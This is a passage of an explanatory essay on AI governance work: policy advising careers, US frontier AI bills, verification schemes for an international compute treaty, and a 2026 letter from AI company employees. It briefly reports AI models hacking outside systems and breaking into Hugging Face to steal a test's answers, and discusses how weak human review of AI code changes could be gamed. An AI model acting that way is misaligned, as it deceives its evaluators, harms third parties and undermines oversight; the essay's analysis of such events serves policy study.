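Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi in May 2026 that people without a background in AI could move into policy roles in a couple of months. He suggested asking target organisations what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. That timeline is plausible for a think tank, but posts that require a security clearance take longer to get, and non-citizens can't get some posts.

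Researchers can also help without leaving their jobs. Reuel and colleagues list advisory groups at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and secondments to the EU's AI Office. They say much of this work can be part-time.

### Advising compared with a research career

Safety research and policy advising both require an understanding of how modern AI systems work. Researchers need to produce new results, while advisers more often have to explain existing ones, for example to a senator's aide with an hour to prepare for a hearing. Technical governance research lies between the two and uses many of the same skills as safety research. For jobs inside government, 80,000 Hours considers political and bureaucratic skills equally important. Some people who take these jobs spend more time in meetings than building things.

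80,000 Hours judges that advisers earn less than technical staff at frontier companies, and that the gap widens with seniority. It also judges that advisers have less job security, especially if their posts depend on government funding, political appointments or short contracts. Its review gives no salary figures or rates of job loss. A safety researcher who moves from a university or non-profit may give up much less income than one who leaves a frontier company.

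The evidence on demand is also limited. 80,000 Hours says that there are far more open roles than people qualified to fill them, but gives no count of either. Todd mentioned surveys of organisations, but these covered organisations that 80,000 Hours already thought impactful, and many named operations staff as their main shortage. He added that there was still a huge need for people in policy and government. He gave figures for METR, which had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate, the list would take about four to eight years to finish. These figures show a shortage at one organisation, and some of the projects would suit a researcher better than a policy adviser.

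80,000 Hours aims to help people move into such careers, and its main funder also funds work on AI risk. Its advisers know the field well, but they have reason to pay more attention to vacancies than to applicants who are rejected.

Advisers usually wait longer than researchers to find out whether their work has succeeded. They may wait years for a bill to pass, and longer to learn whether the law changed what companies do. Policymakers also have no direct way to steer safety research towards the problems they need solved, according to *A key bottleneck for effective AI governance*, a LessWrong post. The post suggests that they tell a technical team what they want to regulate. The team would then look for a solution and return it as part of a policy proposal. Researchers would learn earlier whether a method is useful, though much more is needed to turn a policymaker's interest into a working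 law.

Whether advisers get public credit for their work depends on the post. Think tank researchers publish under their own names, as technical researchers do, and can point to a bill that adopts a definition they wrote. A congressional aide's work appears under the member's name.

### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

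The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, only seven weeks after a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version based duties on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Trahan later revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

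Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | A question left to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | By blocking dangerous models | How dangerous is too dangerous, when the bill sets no binding safety standards? |
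| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing the approval a model needs before release | How much can a company change an approved model before it needs approval again? |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | By blocking release, or with an emergency order | How can anyone measure the rate at which capabilities grow? |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Independent evaluators | By blocking or deterring deployment | Does deployment include use inside the company? |

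The choice of who tests the models determines where technical staff are needed. If private organisations test them, officials have to judge the testers. Testing by government evaluators requires CAISI to recruit people whom AI companies could pay far more.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A court would have to separate what the model did on its own from what its user asked for. If a user tells an agent to "get the data" and it breaks into another company's system, the answer may depend on logs of the agent's instructions and reasoning, so someone has to decide in advance which logs companies must keep.

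### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They would apply only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Developers would have to test for biological risks, cyber risks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of the developers' evaluations and risk reports. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong.

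In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic wanted more than the transparency laws it had supported in 2025. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By 2026, he considered the risks clear enough to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He left open more aggressive measures if AI came to resemble material for nuclear weapons.

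A fixed threshold covers a given level of capability only temporarily. If the compute needed for that level halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, and a model took 10²⁶ operations in July 2026, a model of the same capability would take about 2 × 10²⁵ by January 2028. That would be below the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act but still above Anthropic's. The regulator therefore needs a way to update the threshold and technical staff who can tell when to do so.

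Anthropic's later draft bill, which leaked in October, would have made this harder. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that under the bill the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators could have certified themselves, although in June Anthropic had asked governments and industry to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

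Under the draft, the department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to officials or evaluators. Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism, and a court can provide it. But the department would need its own experts to build a detailed case, possibly while the model was already in use. Hashim does credit the draft with good security provisions and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later called the draft's language on overriding other laws "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

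The episode also shows the limits of advice from a company policy team. Its members may know more about frontier models than anyone in Congress, but they represent a company that would have to follow the law.

### Which advice affects pace?

Much of a technical adviser's work has no direct effect on how fast the frontier advances. Chip export controls can slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones. Transparency rules make companies disclose to the public what they are doing. MONITOR's licences could delay releases without slowing development, unless they also cover companies' internal use of their models. Anthropic's June proposal would leave out internal use if "deployment" means only release to customers, even though it lists automated AI research among the four risks.

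The SAFE draft is the first of these bills to address pace directly. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Another clause would let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

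Enforcing a limit on capability growth requires measuring that growth. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic, for example, had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If CAISI had capped growth at 1.5 times the old rate, the estimate would suggest a breach, but the company could plausibly deny it because the low end of the range was under the cap. CAISI would need better measurements or a cap that left room for error. It would also have to choose the period over which the limit applies, since a company that makes one large advance a year could break a monthly limit while keeping to an annual one.

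Limits on inputs are easier to check if the input is compute. But at Carlsmith's rate of algorithmic progress, a company that used the same amount of training compute every year would still gain as much each year as if its compute had grown 2.8 times. To hold that yearly gain to a doubling, CAISI would have to cut the company's training compute by about 29% a year. The cut could be smaller if the rules also limited compute for experiments, because researchers would then find better algorithms more slowly.

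Human oversight is harder to define than it sounds. If AI systems propose 2,000 code changes a day and ten engineers have to approve them, each engineer has about two and a half minutes per change in an eight-hour day. The company can truthfully report that a person approved every change. Whether that oversight is meaningful depends on how difficult the changes are to understand and how often the engineers catch deliberately planted errors, which a regulator could test.

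The timing of the draft's measures may matter as much as their wording. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If frontier AI advances at twice its earlier pace, it will make as much progress in those 18 months as it previously made in three years.

In the earlier hypothetical field of 1,000 equally productive researchers, a year of advising contributes as much as a year of research if it raises the chance of a 12-month slowdown by 0.1 percentage points. An adviser who works on pacing one day a week has about 50 days to achieve that. The other four days, spent on general policy work, may still help because they build the trust and knowledge of procedure that an adviser needs when a pacing clause comes up. FRONTIER went from draft to bill in seven weeks, which would have been too little time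 for a newcomer to acquire either.

Researchers have a little more time to contribute to the SAFE draft. Beyer said on 19 November that the sponsors were still seeking expert input on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A researcher who can define capability growth in a way that an inspector could measure could send the sponsors that definition without changing careers.

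## 2025 and 2026: research on verifying an international agreement

The bills in Congress could restrain only companies subject to American law. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer slowdown needs an agreement between governments that distrust each other. As the example of companies A and B showed, a deal requires less trust when each side can check the other better.

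The lack of such checks already affects policy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that lawmakers in both countries have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. US export controls on chips also block harmless uses along with military ones. The government could restrict less if it could check how buyers used the chips.

Under the scheme, each country first declares where its large collections of AI chips are and what they are doing, and inspectors then look for cheating. A country might lie about what a declared chip computed, report a forbidden activity truthfully and hope that nobody notices, run undeclared work on declared chips, or keep some chips secret. A sensible cheat would pick the method that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors catch 95% of false reports but only 30% of hidden sites, the cheat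 would build a hidden site, and the scheme would be about 30% effective.

### Locating the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of possible methods written for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Few companies are involved in producing the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could also count the chips already in data centres and install cameras to confirm that none leave. This work could start immediately with existing technology.

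Future chips might report their location by answering messages from servers in known places. The delay would show how far away a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 km from the server. But the chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

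Chips that companies sold before the agreement are harder to find. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a standard unit in this work. Satellite images can reveal a site with 10,000 of them by its size, electrical substations and heat. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need about 700 kilowatts plus power for cooling, as much as a factory might use. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car.

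Sales records and interviews with technicians can narrow the search. Hiding a large site also requires help. An underwater data centre, for example, would be hidden from satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could report it.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to catch violations. They read the literature and asked 18 specialists, in fields from hardware to international relations, to point out errors or answer narrower technical questions. The interviews tested details of the proposals and did not measure how many experts think verification would work.

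One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, which could record what the chip runs and sign the record. Confidential Computing, a related feature, could let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model. These features offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but a cheater can attack the hardware, and such attacks have succeeded before. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

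Network taps avoid some of this because they are separate devices that sample the data passing between chips. Inspectors compare the samples with the job the operator declared. Both sides can examine the devices beforehand and fit them to existing chips. However, an operator could encrypt the traffic, and tapping all of it would mean redesigning some of the hardware around the chips.

Another set of devices would measure power use, temperature and similar signals. Inspectors would re-run random parts of the declared work on a secure computer that both sides trust, then check whether the declared work accounts for all the power and time the chips used. A cheat could invent training records, so inspectors would also need tests to detect fakes. Small amounts of undeclared work could still go undetected because of measurement error.

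The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, all of which rely on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. A government can lower it further by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely, and automating work so that it needs fewer people. Staff can lie in interviews. Intelligence agencies don't need the suspect's cooperation, but other countries may be unable to check the agencies' reports.

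Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies can all fail if a small, loyal team keeps its secret. Three independent layers of verification that each catch 40% of violations together catch 78%, but if they all miss the same cases, they catch only 40%. Until the technical layers work, these three methods therefore provide protection closer to that of one layer than of three.

### MIRI's draft agreement

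MIRI's researchers published their draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would form an executive council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could later admit some of them.

The main limits apply to FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
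|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as some medical uses |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows. The researchers set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

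Countries would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a monitored site. That deadline looks optimistic, since an appendix to the draft puts registration of the smallest clusters in the second year. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

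The draft also bans designing better AI chips and doing research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb AI hardware, including in countries that never joined. MIRI's researchers spelled this out to make the deterrent clear, but the provision means a false alarm could start a war.

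Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could demand access to a suspect site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council has to agree unanimously to each inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other side would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide how to treat the veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no such right of refusal.

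### How long a prohibited run would take

The number of chips determines how long a cheat would have to stay hidden:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 29 days on 1,000 chips and about 1,800 days, or five years, on 16 chips. Clusters too small to require registration are therefore too slow to be of much use for a prohibited run, but a hidden site with 1,000 chips could finish one in about a month.

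The draft assumes faster, 8-bit arithmetic and about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip. At that speed, 16 chips reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the prohibited level in two years. Someone could also link small clusters, and even at the slower speed, 20 groups of 16 chips would reach the prohibited level in 90 days. The draft forbids this, but each group would look legal on its own, so the draft also bans research on spreading training across unmonitored sites.

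Measurement error also makes sensors alone a poor way to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in large data centres. If inspectors can account for the work of a 100,000-chip data centre to within 5%, the unaccounted-for 5% equals the work of 5,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁴-operation run every six days. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to detect thousands of chips running for months, but 3,000 chips running for three months do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times the limit.

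Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips instead. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links outside it. The slow links could carry text to users but would be too slow for the repeated exchanges of weight updates that groups need to train a large model together. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 140 gigabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, it takes almost four hours, and a training run may need thousands. A single group could still complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 226 days, so the restriction gives other checks more time but does not replace them.

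More efficient algorithms weaken all these limits, as they do the thresholds in the bills before Congress. The draft uses a rate close to Carlsmith's, in which the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins.

| Years later | FLOP for the same capability | Days on 16 chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ | Days on 16 chips at the draft's speed |
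|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,808 | 731 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 603 | 244 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 201 | 81 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 | 27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 | 9 |

A few months into the fifth year, the run would need less than 10²² FLOP, so it would no longer require any approval. A single discovery could make this happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. The technical body could lower its thresholds in response, but it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

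### Detecting banned research

Stopping algorithmic progress is harder than stopping large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Clusters that small would not appear on the draft's register, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

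However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. They also need large clusters to train a powerful model with their discoveries. Scher therefore recommends checking the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still make discoveries, but it would have difficulty using them on the largest clusters without being detected.

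Making the research illegal would also discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take 42 years instead of about four. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the same gain would take about 13 years. Either way, even a ban that some people broke could keep the limits on computation useful for much longer.

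The ban becomes easier to evade once AI systems can do the research themselves. At present, inspectors might have to track thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, but AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. But a secret data centre with capable models would no longer need many researchers who might reveal it, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

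MIRI's draft agreement lets people keep running existing models, partly because the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. METR's finding that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic in 2026 weakens that assumption. Inspectors would now have to check both what people ask models to do and whether anyone is training new ones. Companies already screen requests for prohibited uses, but proving to a foreign government that the screening covers every relevant chip would be much harder.

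Scher lists 28 methods. For covert projects, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has given them more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared companies, he prefers automated review of code and model use, with people checking only suspicious cases. He also includes research into lie detection, which Baker and colleagues decline to recommend because governments could abuse it.

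### Ending the restrictions

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement they see no way out of. MIRI's draft has no end date. MIRI researchers suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment research has succeeded for years and experts agree that the methods work, among other conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which Lennart Finke published in July 2026, surveys treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, the ozone layer and other subjects. None of these treaties defines the point at which it has achieved its purpose and ends.

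Finke compares several possible conditions for ending the restrictions. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the period preparing to race as soon as it ends. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent its authority. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, since much more capable models could be dangerous even if old ones were safe. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could also cause an accident deliberately.

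He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Because governments would have to agree to an extension, a country that wanted to resume development could refuse one. Under MIRI's indefinite term, by contrast, a government that wanted to keep the restrictions could prolong them after the danger had passed.

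The proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. He wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up, and says he would omit the clause if no outsider realistically could. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country has to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Without that condition, a country with 100,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ run within a month of leaving. Few governments would accept the condition easily, though, because leaving would mean giving up their AI industry.

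### Objections and replies

Companies fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. One solution is to test models on a secure computer that releases very little information, perhaps only whether a model passed. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and the computer releases one kilobyte a day, copying them would take more than 2 million years. This limit protects training methods much less, because a description of one may fit on a page. MIRI's list of approved methods reduces this problem, because a training run that uses only listed methods should have few algorithmic secrets to expose. Inspectors would still need access to the training data.

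Inspection could also give governments dangerous powers. Counting chips has close precedents, such as the full-time inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear plant since 1978. A research ban intrudes more on people's lives. MIRI's draft suggests that governments monitor where AI researchers work, and Scher warns that officials could misuse such measures for political repression. MIRI's researchers reply that a company racing to superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This may justify the risk to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't prevent abuse. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several countries to approve any remote shutdown of chips, which would help prevent one kind of abuse.

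A determined state might cheat successfully anyway. The low limit on training gives inspectors some room for error, because a single run slightly above it would probably not be catastrophic. With 1,000 hidden chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eight years, long enough for someone to disclose it or for an intelligence agency to notice. Better algorithms would also reduce this margin.

MIRI's researchers mostly concede the objection that political will is lacking. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration, direct lines between officials, and advance notice of large training runs. Baker and colleagues point out that rivals cooperated quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a comparable AI crisis occurred, governments could choose only from methods that someone had already developed. Waiting for a crisis has a drawback,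 because more chips would be in unknown places by then.

### Which methods are ready

| State of development | Methods |
|---|---|
| In use, mostly in other fields | Inspections, cameras and seals, satellite images, whistleblower rewards, interviews, intelligence gathering |
| Early versions exist | Confidential Computing, signed records of what a chip ran, automated review of code and model use |
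| Proposed or in early research | Taps on all traffic between chips, sensors that account for all chip use, tamper-proof servers that refuse prohibited work, testing computers that rival states both trust |

The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. In a small trial of Confidential Computing for AI, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The participants were cooperating, and the technology has not been shown to withstand a hostile government. In June 2026, Scher still expected methods for verifying chip use to need substantial research.

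Scher and Thiergart wanted an early start on secure processors that sit beside existing AI chips, save snapshots of the chips' memory and control which other chips they can communicate with. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Their other priorities included trusted data centres and chips that can run models but not train them.

Few people do this research. The main employers behind the work described here are MIRI's technical governance team and the Technology and Security Policy Center at RAND, an American research institute. One of Baker's co-authors works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. In early 2025, most of the technical problems that Baker and colleagues listed were receiving little or no attention. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on secure processors of this kind, enough for about 14 person-years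 of work at $300,000 each, including equipment. In 2025, funders announced another $2–10 million for a broader range of hardware.

Baker and colleagues say that experience in computer security research is the most useful background, but that people who know machine learning, distributed computing or chip design can also contribute. Several of the security experts they interviewed said the problem differed from their usual work. A security engineer can normally trust the chip maker or the cloud provider, but when verifying an international agreement, a government might direct all of them to deceive the inspector.

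### Verification compared with technical safety research

The results of verification engineering, like those of technical safety research, are fairly easy to evaluate. An engineer can publish a design and invite others to break it, and a successful attack is easy to recognise. Researchers can also get academic credit for this work. Scher and Finke both presented their papers at a technical governance workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

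The benefit of verification work depends much more on other people than that of alignment work, because a company can adopt a better alignment method by itself, but even a perfect treaty sensor achieves little if no government wants a treaty. In the earlier hypothetical field of 1,000 equally productive researchers, a five-year halt would add 60,000 researcher-months. If there is a 10% chance that governments will seriously seek such a halt, a researcher's year of verification work must raise their chance of success, once they try, by 0.2 percentage points to add the 12 researcher-months that it takes. That seems plausible for someone who solves a problem that would otherwise block the agreement, but much less so for someone who improves a method that governments could do without.

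Some of the work would be useful even without a treaty. The same methods could help check compliance with a domestic limit on compute or show that exported chips are doing only permitted work. The secure hardware could also help companies protect their models from theft.

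## July to September 2026: employees of AI companies ask for a way to slow down

Methods for verifying an agreement are of little use until a government wants an agreement. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needed them.

### What employees can do that outsiders cannot

Employees see models before the public does, and they know which warnings their managers have received. On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A reporter can learn about such warnings only from people or documents inside the company.

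Inside knowledge also helps employees hold a company to its promises. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the models that broke into Hugging Face might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm this. An employee with access to the test results can form their own view and press managers to act on it.

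Companies also need their employees' labour. An employee who considers a project too dangerous can refuse to work on it, move to safety research or resign. One person doing this barely slows a company that employs thousands, but a large group might slow it noticeably.

Employees can also show people at rival companies that they support a slowdown. In the example of companies A and B, neither will slow down unless it thinks the other probably will. Executives who agree between themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. An engineer who publicly supports a slowdown gives the rival's staff a reason to expect cooperation without making a deal on the company's behalf.

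### A pledge to stop work if others do

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that researchers each promise to stop capabilities research for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier company made the same promise. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The provisional list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

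The proposal starts with a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what was stopping them. If enough were willing, organisers would build a secure website. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would keep the names secret unless every company reached *N*. Until then, it would publish only the number of pledges at each company, without naming the companies.

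The condition protects people from stopping alone, but it also means that too few pledges at one company can block everyone else. Suppose *N* is 50 and three of the companies have 27, 98 and 125 pledges. The 223 people at the second and third companies have to wait until another 23 sign at the first. A lower *N* would be easier to reach, but the walkout might then be too small to slow anyone down.

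Secrecy is hard to guarantee, because the organisers have to check that someone works at a company without the company finding out. The proposal's author doubted that anyone could verify a work email address without any risk. The survey would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, and so a university or similar partner.

Signatories could lose their jobs if the walkout went ahead. Those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States got their education abroad, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Researchers in China might face worse consequences than losing a job.

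One commenter objected that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The commenter also estimated that the companies they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. The author thought companies still needed their researchers but agreed that this might not last.

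The model for the pledge was a moratorium on mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones). The biologists who had pioneered the research agreed to that moratorium themselves. The person who proposed the pledge could not lead it and offered the idea to anyone who wanted to. It is unclear whether anyone took it up.

### The July letter

Employees did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that required much less of them. It appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

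The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

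An early version of the page listed 1,171 names. By the next day there were 1,224, Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

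Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research on AI systems improving themselves pointed to the same need. OpenAI was more guarded, saying AI might at some point speed up frontier development so much that the world would have to pace it. It hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools.

### What the signatures show

Andrew Trask, who founded OpenMined, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July.

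| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. Trask counted signatories by searching the web page for company names, and LinkedIn's employee counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. The Google figure is the hardest to interpret, because some signatories gave their employer as Google, which employs far more than 10,000 people. The totals also include staff who do no research. If half of Anthropic's listed employees did technical work and all its signatories were among them, about 20% of its technical staff had signed.

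Signing was voluntary, so the letter cannot show what the other 96% think. Some may disagree with it, while others may not have seen it or may worry about their jobs. The share of employees who signed is five times as high at Anthropic as at Google, but Anthropic's employees are not necessarily five times as worried, because their chief executive signed and they could add their names without fear of displeasing him.

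The letter shows that at least a thousand people who build frontier models were willing to say publicly that the world might need to slow their work, including several who direct that work. Their signatures are stronger evidence than those of a similar group of outsiders would be, because they know more about the models and have more to lose from a slowdown.

A survey of randomly chosen researchers would show more than the letter does. If a trusted organisation surveyed 200 at each company and all of them answered, it could estimate support for a slowdown to within about seven percentage points. It could also ask separately about preparing for a slowdown and starting one, which was not possible with the letter.

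### What the signatories wanted

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories. "They don't want a pause," he told Nolan. He said they were worried about how fast AI was advancing and wanted the option of slowing it later, with a third party to support them.

Soares, MIRI's president, thought the letter understated the danger. He objected to the opening, which says that AI could make the future much better but that this is not guaranteed. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. He also thought readers and signatories could differ over whether "emerging risks" meant the break-ins of 2026 or the end of humanity. He wanted the letter to say that society might need the option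 to stop before automated AI research got out of control. He was still glad that the letter existed and praised its clear request for help.

Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and justified because it let people support the preparations without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act.

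The signatories' comments were more varied than Wildeford's summary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing a halt and promised to fight a permanent pause. A politician can therefore cite all 1,224 signatories in support of building the tools, but cannot tell from their signatures how many would support using them now.

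A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that the letter would work. The commenter argued that employees have power over their managers, as OpenAI's staff showed when they pressed the board to bring back Altman as chief executive, but that this letter was addressed to a government that did not want to share control of an important military technology. The commenter added that physicists' letters opposing nuclear weapons had not influenced policy much. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, considered such letters very useful because officials often don't know which issues matter, and a credible public signal gives them cover to act.

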